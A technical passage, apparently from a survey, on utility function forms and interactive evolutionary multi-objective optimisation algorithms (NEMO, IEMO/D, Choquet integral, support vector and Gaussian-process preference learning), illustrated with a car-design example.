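The weighted sum is the special case in which every marginal utility function is a straight line. An additive function can also describe someone who cares a lot about fixing a bad score and little about improving a good one. Suppose each objective is worth its score up to 0.5, and anything above 0.5 counts at a quarter of the rate, so that a score of 0.9 is worth 0.6. Car B then totals 1.5, and the other four original cars total 1.3 each. This additive function therefore ranks B first, which no weighted sum could do.

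Each weight λᵢ measures the value of going from the worst level of an objective to the best, so it depends on the range of levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set the weights by asking which objective is "more important". If the team dropped every car with a comfort score above 0.5 and rescaled comfort to run from 0 to 1 again, comfort's weight would have to fall, even though the buyer's tastes had not changed.

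Smith and Dyer describe a related error in finding the marginal functions. They consider a person who values a life as quality × √years × a function of yearly spending. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this person's preferences are additive. The marginal function for quality in that sum is a logarithm, which puts the halfway point between 0.2 and 1 at about 0.447. With 50 years to live, the person would give up 40 of them for either half of the improvement, from 0.2 to 0.447 or from 0.447 to 1. But if an analyst asks which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, because for a fixed lifespan the value is proportional to quality.

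Putting 0.6 into a sum can rank lives in the wrong order. Doing so is right only if an improvement in one objective is worth the same whatever the levels of the others, a further assumption called difference independence. Smith and Dyer argue that most practitioners make this assumption without saying so. One of their examples is a US Air Force study that scored 43 system concepts on 134 attributes. Algorithms that learn from comparisons of whole solutions largely avoid this error, because every answer involves a trade-off.

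### Independence for gambles

Gambles require stronger conditions. A group of objectives is utility independent of the rest if preferences over gambles on that group do not depend on the levels at which the other objectives are fixed. Utility independence implies preferential independence, since a sure outcome is a gamble that yields that outcome with probability 1.

Additive preferences over guaranteed outcomes do not imply utility independence. Suppose a buyer's utility is √(safety + comfort). The buyer ranks cars by the sum, so their preferences over guaranteed outcomes are additive. An untested crash structure gives a safety score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If comfort is 0, the expected utility is 0.5, the same as for a guaranteed safety score of 0.25. If comfort is 1, the expected utility is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, the same as for a guaranteed safety score of 0.46. The buyer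 is more willing to gamble on safety in a comfortable car, so safety is not utility independent of comfort.

Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, suggest testing for utility independence by asking the decision-maker which certain score on one objective is as good as a gamble on that objective. The analyst repeats the question with the same gamble at three evenly spaced levels of the other objective and checks that the answers agree within reasonable error.

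Additive independence is stronger still. Suppose a car buyer faces two 50–50 gambles on safety and comfort. The first gives (good, good) or (bad, bad), and the second gives (good, bad) or (bad, good). Both offer an even chance of good safety and an even chance of good comfort, so additive independence requires the buyer to be indifferent between them, whatever levels "good" and "bad" stand for. A buyer who thinks comfort has no value without safety would choose the first, and one who mainly wants to avoid a car that is bad on both would choose the second.

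### Deriving the two-objective formula

Abdellaoui and Gonzales show what follows if safety and comfort are each utility independent of the other. Let U(s, c) be the utility of a car with safety s and comfort c, scaled so that U(0, 0) = 0 and U(1, 1) = 1.

With comfort fixed at any level c, the buyer ranks gambles on safety as they would with comfort fixed at 0. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and their zero point, so

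U(s, c) = α(c) U(s, 0) + β(c)

for some positive α(c). Setting s = 0 shows that β(c) = U(0, c). The same argument with the objectives swapped gives

U(s, c) = γ(s) U(0, c) + U(s, 0)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives, for s and c above 0,

(α(c) − 1) / U(0, c) = (γ(s) − 1) / U(s, 0)

The left side depends only on c and the right side only on s, so both must equal a constant, k. That makes α(c) equal to 1 + k U(0, c), and substituting this into the first equation gives

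U(s, c) = U(s, 0) + U(0, c) + k U(s, 0) U(0, c)

Finally, write U(s, 0) as k₁u₁(s) and U(0, c) as k₂u₂(c), where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. The result is the multilinear form:

U(s, c) = k₁u₁(s) + k₂u₂(c) + k k₁k₂ u₁(s)u₂(c)

Since U(1, 1) = 1, the three coefficients k₁, k₂ and k k₁k₂ add up to 1.

Suppose k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3. The coefficient on the product is then 0.4, and k is about 4.44. If "good" is 1 and "bad" is 0, the all-or-nothing gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the mixed one has 0.3, so this buyer treats safety and comfort as complements. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, the coefficient is −0.4, the mixed gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, and the two objectives are substitutes. A buyer who is indifferent between the gambles must have k₁ + k₂ = 1, which makes k zero and the function additive. So once the analyst has established utility independence in both directions,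 asking whether the buyer is indifferent between these two gambles is enough to test for additivity.

### Three forms for more objectives

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa extended these results to any number of objectives in 1976. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* sets out their three forms, which differ greatly in how many scaling constants they need:

| Condition | Form of the utility function | Free constants for five objectives |
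|---|---|---|
| Each objective is utility independent of the others | Multilinear: a term for every objective and every product of two or more | 30 |
| Every group of objectives is utility independent of the rest | Multiplicative: 1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)…(1 + kk₅u₅), or additive | 5 |
| Additive independence | Additive: U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k₅u₅ | 4 |

With five objectives, the multilinear form has 31 constants, one for each non-empty group of objectives. They must add up to 1, so 30 are free. The multiplicative form has k₁ to k₅ and k, but setting every uᵢ to 1 gives 1 + k = (1 + kk₁)…(1 + kk₅), which determines k from the others and leaves five free. The additive form has five constants that add up to 1, so four are free. All three forms also need the five single-objective functions. With ten objectives, the multilinear, multiplicative and additive forms have 1,022, 10 and 9 free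 constants, which helps explain why Keeney and Raiffa recommended only the last two forms for four or more objectives.

Checking utility independence for every group of objectives would be laborious, but *Multiplicative Utility Functions* proves that only as many assumptions are needed as there are objectives. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two objectives or gambles on one. The paper applies the method to a six-objective decision about Mexico City's airports.

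### Which condition matters for comparing designs

Since most interactive algorithms never ask about gambles, preferential independence is usually the condition at stake. For such comparisons, the multiplicative form adds nothing to the additive one. The buyer with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 has

1 + 4.44U = (1 + 1.33u₁)(1 + 1.33u₂)

Taking logarithms keeps the order of the cars and turns the product into a sum, ln(1 + 1.33u₁) + ln(1 + 1.33u₂). An additive function therefore ranks all the cars correctly, even though the buyer strongly prefers the all-or-nothing gamble. More generally, mutual preferential independence guarantees an additive ranking of outcomes that are certain, as *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* explains, but it does not make the utility function for gambles additive.

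The multilinear form can go further, because each pair of objectives has its own constant. One function for the buyer who pays for comfort only in a safe car is

U = 0.4 × lightness + 0.25 × safety + 0.05 × comfort + 0.3 × safety × comfort

H has 0.2 less lightness than G, a loss worth 0.08, and 0.5 more comfort. At a safety score of 0.2, each unit of comfort is worth 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, so the gain is worth 0.055 and G is preferred. At a safety score of 0.8, each unit is worth 0.29, so the gain is worth 0.145 and H is preferred, a reversal that no additive function can reproduce.

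### A product model learned from comparisons

Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016), in *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, multiply the single-objective utilities together:

U = u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₂) × … × uₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two parameters control its shape, so it can be close to a straight line, bend either way, or jump sharply near a threshold. A product of these functions is close to zero whenever one factor is, and Dewancker and colleagues expected it to suit nonlinear preferences better than a sum, especially where one objective has a minimum acceptable level. The decision-maker compares two sets of scores at a time and may call them equal.

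This distinguishes the product model from a weighted sum, but less so from a general additive function. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so the model also requires preferential independence wherever the scores are above zero. Its advantage is that a very low score on one objective can outweigh everything else. For the same reason, it can't exactly match a weighted sum, in which a score of 0 on one objective lowers the total by only a limited amount.

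Dewancker and colleagues tested the model on nine hidden utility functions, with simulated decision-makers and ten questions per objective. They compared the learned and true rankings of 10,000 random sets of scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the algorithm chose the pairs whose difference in utility was most uncertain, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.96 for weighted sums and about 0.9 for two versions of the F-score, which balances two measures of a classifier's accuracy. Choosing pairs at random gave a higher correlation for three of the four weighted sums.

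The correlation was much lower for functions with thresholds, at 0.69 for a function of two objectives with one threshold, and 0.33 and 0.26 for two functions of three objectives. Much of this drop probably comes from the correlation measure. The simulated decision-makers treated all solutions that missed a threshold as equal, while the model's rising curves almost always rank one above another. If the random scores were spread evenly and the correlation used the standard correction for ties, a model that ranked every other pair correctly could reach only about 0.80, 0.39 and 0.31. Relative to these limits, the product model learned the thresholds fairly well.

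### Why the Chebyshev function fails the test

The Chebyshev function with equal weights ranks each car by its worst score. Two cars with a lightness of 0.2 and a comfort of 0.9 tie even if one has a safety score of 0.5 and the other 0.9, because the worst score of both is 0.2. If both cars had a lightness of 0.9 instead, their worst scores would be 0.5 and 0.9, and the safer car would win. So the function breaks the strict definition even for a single objective, because a tie at one level of lightness becomes a preference at another.

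The usual fix adds a tiny multiple of the sum of the scores to the worst score. More safety is then always better, but trade-offs still depend on the other objectives. Suppose one car scores 0.7 for lightness and 0.4 for comfort, and another scores 0.5 for both. If both cars score 0.2 for safety, their worst scores are equal, and the decision-maker prefers the first car because its sum is larger. If both score 0.9 for safety, their worst scores are 0.4 and 0.5, and the decision-maker prefers the second. An algorithm that fits an additive function to these preferences will get one of the comparisons wrong, however flexible its marginal functions are.

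### Letting objectives interact

The Choquet integral includes the weighted sum and the worst score as special cases. *Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization with Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) uses it as the preference model in a search for good facility locations. The integral uses a number μ, called a capacity, for each group of objectives instead of a weight for each objective. The capacity is 0 for the empty group and 1 for the full group, and it never decreases when an objective is added to a group.

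To score a car, the Choquet integral starts with the worst score, which the car achieves on every objective. It then adds each further increase in score, multiplied by the capacity of the group of objectives that reach it. Suppose each objective alone has a capacity of 0.2, lightness and safety together have 0.6, and each of the other pairs has 0.5. Car A scores 0.9 on lightness, 0.2 on safety and 0.5 on comfort. All three objectives reach 0.2, lightness and comfort go on to 0.5, and lightness alone reaches 0.9:

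0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.43

On the same basis, B scores 0.5, D 0.45, C 0.43 and E 0.42, so the balanced car comes first. If the capacity of each group is the sum of the capacities of its objectives, the integral is a weighted sum. If every group except the full one has a capacity of 0, the integral equals the worst score.

Five objectives need 30 free capacities, as many as the multilinear form has constants. The usual simplification allows interactions only between pairs, which cuts the number to 14. In the example, it gives

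U = 0.2 × (lightness + safety + comfort) + 0.2 × min(lightness, safety) + 0.1 × min(lightness, comfort) + 0.1 × min(safety, comfort)

This is linear in the unknown coefficients, so each comparison is again a linear constraint. Another drawback of the Choquet integral is that it compares scores across objectives, so a lightness of 0.5 must be as good, in some meaningful sense, as a safety score of 0.5. An additive function does not require this comparability, because each objective has its own marginal function.

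Generalised additive models instead add up functions of small groups of objectives, which may overlap. For the buyer whose taste for comfort depends on safety, and who might also care more about lightness in a safe car, the model could be

U = f(lightness, safety) + g(safety, comfort)

The model assumes that the buyer is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same joint probabilities for each pair of objectives in the formula. With three objectives of ten levels each, it needs at most 200 numbers, compared with 30 for an additive function and 1,000 for a function with no structure. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* argues that most realistic problems fall between those two extremes.

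The difficulty lies in asking about the parts. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out that one utility function can be split up in infinitely many ways. Adding any function of safety to f and subtracting it from g changes both parts and leaves every car's utility the same. A question about f alone therefore has no definite answer. One solution is to use the utilities of complete cars in which some objectives stay at a reference level. In this example, with lightness and comfort at reference levels l₀ and c₀,

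U(l, s, c) = U(l, s, c₀) + U(l₀, s, c) − U(l₀, s, c₀)

Substituting f and g shows that the right side reduces to f(l, s) + g(s, c). Every term on the original right side is the utility of a car the buyer could picture, so questions about it make sense. But someone still has to decide in advance which objectives belong together, and if they leave out an important pair, the model will stay wrong however many questions the buyer answers.

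### How much a wrong assumption costs

An additive model may still be good enough when its assumptions are slightly wrong. Theodor Stewart tested this in two studies with simulated decision-makers.

In *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* (1993), Stewart found that an algorithm had to allow for curved marginal functions, which the study approximated with connected straight lines. Asking for points of indifference, ideally as trade-offs between two objectives, was far more useful than asking for simple preferences. Methods with both features were highly robust to mistakes in the answers. Their solutions were about as good as those from fitting a similar function before the search began, so in this test the gain came more from the shape of the function and the type of question than from interaction.

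Stewart (1996) then left out some of the criteria that mattered to the simulated decision-maker, mixed others together, and added inconsistent answers. Additive functions still identified the true order well, provided that these problems were moderate and the model carefully represented how the value of an improvement changes with the level of performance. This is good evidence that an additive model can work with an imperfect list of objectives. It is weaker evidence that such a model suits the buyer who links comfort to safety, because the simulated preferences were additive over the full, ideal set of criteria.

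Stewart found that one of the most sensitive areas was the decision-maker's reference level, which can shift with the kind of question they answer. A more flexible formula might not solve this problem, because answers given before and after the shift come from different utility functions.

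## Learning a utility function whose form is fixed in advance

Many interactive algorithms fix a family of utility functions, such as all weighted sums or all additive functions, before the decision-maker answers the first question. Each answer rules out the functions inconsistent with it. The functions consistent with every answer so far are called compatible, and the search concentrates on solutions that have high utility under them.

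The choice of family affects what an algorithm concludes from an answer. Suppose the decision-maker prefers car B to car A. The two are equally comfortable, so 0.3 more safety must be worth more than 0.4 more lightness. In a weighted sum, the weight on safety must then be more than 4/3 of the weight on lightness. C has 0.4 more safety than B and only 0.3 less lightness, so every compatible weighted sum ranks C above B. But our decision-maker likes B best, so the algorithm has drawn a false conclusion from a truthful answer. Additive functions with curved parts would allow either ranking of B and C, because safety could be worth a lot up to 0.5 and almost nothing beyond that.

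### Fitting additive functions with a linear programme

Working out a utility function from comparisons or rankings is called ordinal regression. Branke, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization driven by robust ordinal regression*, built it into NSGA-II and named the result NEMO. Their most general family contains every additive function whose marginal utility functions never decrease:

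U = u₁(lightness) + u₂(safety) + u₃(comfort)

The algorithm doesn't need a formula for each marginal function, only its values at the scores that occur. Among A, B and C, lightness and safety take the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and comfort is always 0.5. Adding the top score of 1 on each objective gives ten unknowns: four for lightness, four for safety, and two for comfort. An eleventh variable, ε, is the margin by which the function reproduces the answers. The constraints are:

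1. A score of 0 is worth 0 on every objective, and the three top scores are worth 1 together: u₁(1) + u₂(1) + u₃(1) = 1.
2. A higher score is never worth less, so 0 ≤ u₁(0.2) ≤ u₁(0.5) ≤ u₁(0.9) ≤ u₁(1), and likewise for safety and comfort.
3. If the decision-maker prefers B to A, then U(B) ≥ U(A) + ε. If they are indifferent, the two utilities are equal.

All of these are linear, so a linear programme can find the largest possible ε. If it is positive, at least one compatible function exists. In the third constraint, comfort cancels out and leaves

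u₂(0.5) − u₂(0.2) ≥ u₁(0.9) − u₁(0.5) + ε

The algorithm therefore assumes that the decision-maker's choice between two cars would be the same whether both were very comfortable or both very uncomfortable. Every additive utility function requires this assumption, which is called preferential independence.

A second version divides each objective's range into equal intervals and makes the marginal function linear within each. The unknowns are the values at the breakpoints. With a single interval per objective, the utility function is a weighted sum.

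### Necessary and possible preference

Usually many functions are compatible with the decision-maker's answers, and they rank other pairs of solutions differently. One solution is *necessarily* at least as good as another if its value is at least as high under every compatible function, and *possibly* at least as good if this holds for at least one.

To test whether B is necessarily at least as good as C, the algorithm adds the opposite constraint, U(C) ≥ U(B) + ε, and maximises ε again. If the maximum is not positive, no compatible function ranks C above B, so B is necessarily at least as good. Here the maximum is 0.5. One function that achieves it ignores lightness and comfort, and assigns safety scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The reverse test also gives 0.5, for example with a function that assigns 0.5 to a lightness score of at least 0.5 and another 0.5 to a safety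 score of at least 0.5. B is then worth 1, and A and C are worth 0.5 each. So after one answer, either B or C could still be the better car.

Before the decision-maker has given any answers, one solution is necessarily at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every objective. Each new answer can add necessary preferences and remove possible ones. NEMO sorts the population into layers using the necessary preferences instead of dominance. The first layer contains every solution for which no other solution is necessarily better, and each later layer is formed in the same way from the remaining solutions.

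Within a layer, NEMO still favours solutions that are far from their neighbours, but it measures the distance in utility. It uses a single function for this, the compatible one that most clearly separates the pairs whose order is already settled. If that function gives almost no value to extra safety above 0.5, two cars with safety scores of 0.6 and 0.9 count as close together. Measuring distance in utility also removes the need to put kilograms and crash forces on a common scale by hand.

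A later version, NEMO-II, applies a stricter test by checking whether each solution is the best in the population for at least one compatible function. With weighted sums, and before the decision-maker has given any answers, no solution is necessarily better than B, so NEMO keeps B in the first layer. But no weights put B first, so NEMO-II moves it to a later layer. NEMO-II is also faster. *RIGA* (2023) notes that the number of linear programmes grows in proportion to the population size for NEMO-II, but with its square for NEMO in the worst case. A population of 32 has 992 ordered pairs to test. The simplest version, NEMO-0, ranks all solutions by a single compatible function.

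### A polynomial fitted to rankings

Deb, Sinha, Korhonen and Wallenius (2010), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Method Based on Progressively Approximated Value Functions*, also fit a single function. Every few generations, the decision-maker ranks a small, well-spread sample of solutions. For two objectives, the function is

V = (lightness + k₁ × safety + c₁) × (safety + k₂ × lightness + c₂)

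and with more objectives there is one factor for each. The algorithm looks for the values of k and c that reproduce the ranking with the largest margin, while keeping every factor positive and V increasing in each objective. Because the unknowns multiply each other, this is a nonlinear problem and harder to solve than a linear programme.

If k₁, k₂, c₁ and c₂ are all 0, V is lightness times safety, so B scores 0.25 and A and C each score 0.18. The polynomial can therefore rank first a car that lies in a dent in the Pareto front. If c₁ and c₂ are very large, it ranks cars almost as a weighted sum would.

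The search then uses the value of the second-best solution in the ranking as a threshold. A solution above the threshold counts as dominating any solution below it, even if it is worse on some objective. The search compares two solutions on the same side of the threshold by ordinary dominance. If V is lightness times safety and the threshold is 0.18, a car with scores of (0.4, 0.5) has a value of 0.2 and replaces one with scores of (0.95, 0.15), whose value is about 0.14.

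### Sets of Chebyshev and Lα functions

The Lα-norm combines a solution's shortfalls from the ideal into one number, where lower is better:

L = [(w₁ × (1 − lightness))^α + (w₂ × (1 − safety))^α + (w₃ × (1 − comfort))^α]^(1/α)

The parameter α is at least 1 and controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When α is 1, L is a weighted sum of the shortfalls. As α grows, the largest shortfall counts for more and more, and in the limit L is the Chebyshev function. With all weights set to 1, the four undominated cars have these values:

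| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Infinite (Chebyshev) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

B goes from last to first as soon as α reaches 2. Removing the outer exponent 1/α turns L into a sum without changing the ranking, so every finite α gives additive preferences. The Chebyshev function is not additive, but a large enough α reproduces any finite list of its strict preferences. NEMO's general additive family can therefore fit the answers of a decision-maker with a Chebyshev function, as long as none of those answers is a tie.

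If α is fixed in advance, only the weights remain to be learned. With only lightness and safety as objectives, the weights are w and 1 − w. Under the Chebyshev function, preferring B to A means that w is below 0.615, and preferring B to C means that w is above 0.385. Any w between these bounds fits both answers, whereas no weighted sum could.

*Decomposition-Based Interactive Evolutionary Algorithm for Multiple Objective Optimization* (Tomczyk and Kadzinski, 2020) presents IEMO/D, an algorithm that uses such a range to steer its search. It draws compatible functions at random and uses each as a search direction. For the range above, it might draw w = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and look for a good car for each. A related algorithm, IEMO/I, uses Chebyshev functions. Its first layer contains the solutions that are best for at least one compatible function. It also considers how much each solution adds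 to the overall quality of the population.

The simplest way to draw compatible functions is to generate weights at random and discard any that contradict an answer. This becomes slow as answers accumulate. If each of ten answers halves the set of possible weights, only about one draw in 1,024 is compatible, so finding 50 compatible functions takes about 51,000 draws. After 20 such answers, it takes about 52 million.

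*Efficient preference learning algorithm for interactive evolutionary multi-objective optimization* (2026) addresses this problem with ERS, an evolutionary algorithm that recombines and alters existing utility functions to produce new ones. It favours functions that agree with the decision-maker's answers and differ from their nearest neighbours, so that the final set covers the compatible range roughly evenly. JECDM, a Java software framework for decision support, includes a tutorial in which ERS looks for 50 Chebyshev functions within a limit of 100,000 iterations.

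In experiments reported in *Nowe kierunki w interaktywnej ewolucyjnej optymalizacji wielokryterialnej opartej na holistycznych przykładach preferencji* (Tomczyk, 2020), algorithms that kept many utility functions found considerably better solutions than counterparts that relied on one representative function. An algorithm that relies on one function can favour part of the front only because of that arbitrary choice, when other functions that fit the decision-maker's answers equally well favour other parts.

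Tomczyk also varied the questions asked of simulated decision-makers. IEMO/D usually did best when the questions were spread evenly over the run, which gave the search time to use each answer. Informative pairs worked better than random ones. Pairwise comparisons led to better solutions than full rankings or picking the best of a set, and asking which of two preferences was stronger did slightly better still. This result depends on the assumed effort per answer, because the simulated decision-makers answered the easier questions more often and so covered a wider variety of solutions.

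### When no function fits

Suppose the algorithm assumes a weighted sum, and the decision-maker answers that they prefer D to C, then B to A, then B to C. As the first section showed, no weights put B ahead of both A and C, so the largest possible ε is not positive and no weighted sum is compatible with the answers, even though all three are truthful.

The original NEMO would never reach this point. It presents the decision-maker only with pairs in which neither solution is necessarily better, and once the decision-maker has preferred B to A, every compatible weighted sum ranks C above B. Branke and colleagues present this rule as a way to prevent inconsistent answers. But it also rules out the comparison of B with C, the one that would show that weighted sums are the wrong family. For the same reason, a later answer can never contradict a careless one.

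NEMO-II deletes the oldest answers until some function fits. It first deletes the preference for D over C, which had nothing to do with the conflict, and then the one for B over A. Every weighted sum that agrees with the remaining preference, B over C, ranks A above B, so the decision-maker's favourite car still can't come first.

The algorithm in JECDM's tutorial deletes answers in the same order but then tries to restore them, starting with the most recently given. Restoring B over A would still cause a conflict, but restoring D over C would not, so the algorithm keeps two of the three answers.

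Changing the family of functions works better in this case. NEMO-II-Ch, described in *Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization with Interactive Evolutionary Algorithms*, starts with weighted sums and switches to the Choquet integral when no weighted sum fits. The example capacities from the previous section fit all three answers, as does the Chebyshev function with equal weights.

Curved functions also fail to fit some preferences. Suppose a decision-maker wants either a very light car or a very safe one, and prefers both A and C to the car halfway between them, which scores (0.55, 0.55, 0.5). No Lα function can represent this preference, because it always rates the halfway car at least as high as the worse of A and C. The same is true of the polynomial. When no polynomial fits a ranking, the method of Deb and colleagues uses ordinary dominance until the next ranking, so the search loses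 the guidance but isn't misdirected. A general additive function can fit these preferences if its marginal functions get steeper as scores rise. With squared scores for lightness and safety, for example, A and C are each worth 0.85 and the halfway car 0.605.

Quadt and colleagues left NEMO, IEMO/D and ERS out of their experiments, arguing that such methods cannot handle noise or inconsistency and need the assumed model to match the real one. The first claim is too strong, since NEMO-II and the JECDM version of ERS can both continue after a contradiction. But deleting answers helps mainly when the answers were mistaken or out of date. When the assumed family of utility functions is wrong, deleting answers discards good information and leaves the wrong formula in place.

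### Broad and narrow families

A broader family is more likely to contain a function that fits, but it leaves more questions open. Kadziński, Ghaderi and colleagues (2017), in *Expressiveness and robustness measures for the evaluation of an additive value function*, studied this trade-off in simulations with additive functions. They used two measures of expressiveness, or how well the family can reproduce the answers:

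- the share of simulated cases in which at least one compatible function exists
- the smallest difference in utility between two solutions that the decision-maker compared

Two further measures covered robustness, or how much the compatible functions agree on:

- the number of pairs with a necessary preference
- the number of certain conclusions that do not follow directly from the answers

They varied the number of solutions, objectives and comparisons, the distribution of scores, and the method for placing the breakpoints of the marginal functions. More expressive models were less robust, and they concluded that a useful model has to be a compromise between expressiveness and robustness.

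A model can be more robust in this sense and still be wrong. After the single answer that B is better than A, the weighted sum is more robust than the general additive family because it also implies an order for B and C, but that order is incorrect.

Branke and colleagues tested NEMO with a population of 32 and simulated decision-makers on two problems with two objectives each. In the first problem, the hidden utility function was a weighted sum. With the weighted-sum family, NEMO needed about 40 generations to find a solution as good as the one plain NSGA-II found after 95. NEMO was slower with the general additive family, even with ten times as many answers.

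The second problem had a non-convex front and a Chebyshev utility function hidden from NEMO. With weighted sums, NEMO improved quickly at first, then got worse and settled at the wrong end of the front. With general additive functions, it started slightly more slowly but reached the right area. The NEMO results are averages over only four runs, but weighted sums would be expected to fail on a front of this shape.

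A count of the free numbers in each family gives a rough idea of how much there is to learn. The table shows the counts for five objectives, with the ratings of interpretability that Quadt and colleagues gave to algorithms using each type of function:

| Family | Free numbers | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 4 | High |
| Chebyshev | 4 | Medium |
| Additive, four straight pieces per objective | 19 | Medium |
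| Polynomial | 25 | Medium |

A team can look at four weights and object that comfort counts for too much, which is harder to do with 25 coefficients. But even weights are easy to misread, since they depend on the range of each objective. An algorithm that keeps 50 compatible functions gives the team 50 sets of weights, which makes the result somewhat harder to interpret but avoids relying on a single function.

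The Chebyshev function has as few free parameters as the weighted sum but can rank any car on the Pareto front first, which makes it a better default when little is known about the decision-maker. Tomczyk found support for this with simulated decision-makers who had very different kinds of preferences. The algorithm's performance fell as the fit of the assumed family got worse, and functions that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses represented the preferences much better than functions that do.

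These results led to CIEMO/D, an algorithm that runs several families of utility functions side by side. It gives each family its own part of the population, with fewer solutions for families that conflict more with the decision-maker's answers. In Tomczyk's experiments, CIEMO/D adapted well to different decision-makers and was competitive with algorithms designed for a particular type. However, it uses some of its computing on families that turn out not to fit, and someone still has to include a suitable family at the start.

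## Learning a utility function without fixing its form

CIEMO/D still depends on someone including a suitable family of utility functions. Other algorithms don't need a formula for utility, but they must still make assumptions, because a few answers alone give no information about solutions the decision-maker hasn't seen. Most assume that solutions with similar scores have similar utility. Others assume that utility is constant within box-shaped regions, or that the best solution lies near the one the decision-maker last chose.

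### Support vector ranking

Battiti and Passerini (2009), in *Brain-Computer Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (BC-EMO)*, adapted the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, to learn from rankings. Their algorithm, which later papers call BCEMOA, gives each solution z a utility of

U(z) = w₁φ₁(z) + w₂φ₂(z) + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are features computed from the solution's scores. If the features are the scores themselves, U is a weighted sum. If they include squares and products of scores, U is a polynomial. To find the weights, BCEMOA minimises

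½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …)

subject to one constraint for each pair of solutions that the decision-maker has ranked:

U(preferred solution) − U(other solution) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

Each ξ measures how far the function falls short of reproducing the corresponding preference with a margin of 1, and C sets the penalty for the shortfall. Keeping the weights small favours simple functions.

The method doesn't need to list the features. It only needs a kernel, a function K(z, z′) that measures how similar two solutions are. The learned utility of a new solution is then a weighted total of its similarities to the solutions the decision-maker has ranked. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two sets of scores. It equals 1 for identical solutions, falls towards 0 as they move apart, and can approximate any continuous utility function. If the decision-maker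 prefers B to both A and C, it gives

U(z) = α × [2K(B, z) − K(A, z) − K(C, z)]

for some positive α. This is a hill around B with hollows around A and C, so it can rank first a car that lies in a dent in the Pareto front.

BCEMOA uses the decision-maker's answers to choose the kernel. In Battiti and Passerini's tests with curved utility functions, the candidates were a linear kernel, a quadratic kernel and Gaussian kernels of different widths. BCEMOA fits each candidate to two thirds of the answers and checks how well it predicts the remaining third. It repeats this until each third has been held out once, then picks the kernel with the best predictions.

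The search begins with 200 generations of plain NSGA-II. The decision-maker then ranks a random sample of undominated solutions, and after every further 20 generations they can rank the solutions that the current model rates highest. From the first ranking on, the algorithm sorts solutions by dominance and then by learned utility. Battiti and Passerini use learned utility instead of crowding distance because the population should now gather in the preferred region.

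Dominance has to come first because the learned function can reward worse scores. Suppose BCEMOA uses the linear kernel and C = 100, the value in the published experiments, and the decision-maker again prefers B to both A and C. No weighted sum with non-negative weights fits these answers, but the method allows negative weights. Minimising the training objective gives weights of −10 for lightness, −10 for safety and 0 for comfort. A and C then score −11 and B scores −10, which reproduces both answers with the full margin.

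The same function gives E a score of −9, although B dominates E. Sorting by dominance corrects this mistake, but it can't correct D's score of −7. D is undominated, so it ends up ahead of the decision-maker's favourite.

### Neural ranking

Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, use a small neural network in place of the support vector machine. The network takes a solution's scores and outputs its utility. For each answer that a is better than b, training reduces the loss

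log(1 + exp(u(b) − u(a)))

which is 0.69 when the two utilities are equal and approaches 0 as a pulls ahead. This is the same as fitting the logistic model of noisy answers. In NSGA-II, the output replaces crowding distance. Li and colleagues also connect the network to an algorithm that runs many weighted searches side by side, where it pulls the weights towards those of the highest-rated solutions.

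Their worked example shows the same problem with signs. It has three objectives, all minimised, and a simulated decision-maker who wants them balanced. To keep the example simple, the network has no hidden layer, so it computes a weighted sum. After three comparisons among four solutions, it ranks all four correctly with weights of −2.846, 2.524 and 2.742. Because lower scores are better, the two positive weights reward worse results. The best of the four solutions scores 0.167 on every objective and has a learned utility of 0.40. Worsening its second and third scores to 0.3 would raise its utility to 1.10.

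The choice of examples causes this. Among the four solutions, the second and third objectives fall whenever the first rises, so the answers fit someone who dislikes high values of the first objective just as well as someone who likes high values of the other two.

### Gaussian processes

Support vector machines and neural networks produce a single utility function with no measure of its reliability, whereas a Gaussian process produces a probability distribution over utility functions. Taylor and colleagues used a Gaussian process in a 2021 algorithm that Quadt and colleagues call PBO-R-NSGA-III.

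The prior describes which utility functions are plausible before any answers. It treats the utilities of any set of solutions as jointly normal, usually with mean 0, and a kernel determines how strongly they are related. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

where d is again the distance between the scores. Two nearly identical cars then have nearly the same utility, while the utilities of two very different cars are almost unrelated. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades.

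The likelihood is the probability of the answers given the utilities, and the usual choice is the probit model from the section on questions. Combining it with the prior by Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which has no simple formula. The standard method, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani published in 2005, uses a Laplace approximation. It first finds the most probable utilities u of the compared solutions by minimising

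½ uᵀK⁻¹u − Σ ln Φ((u(preferred) − u(other)) / (√2 σ))

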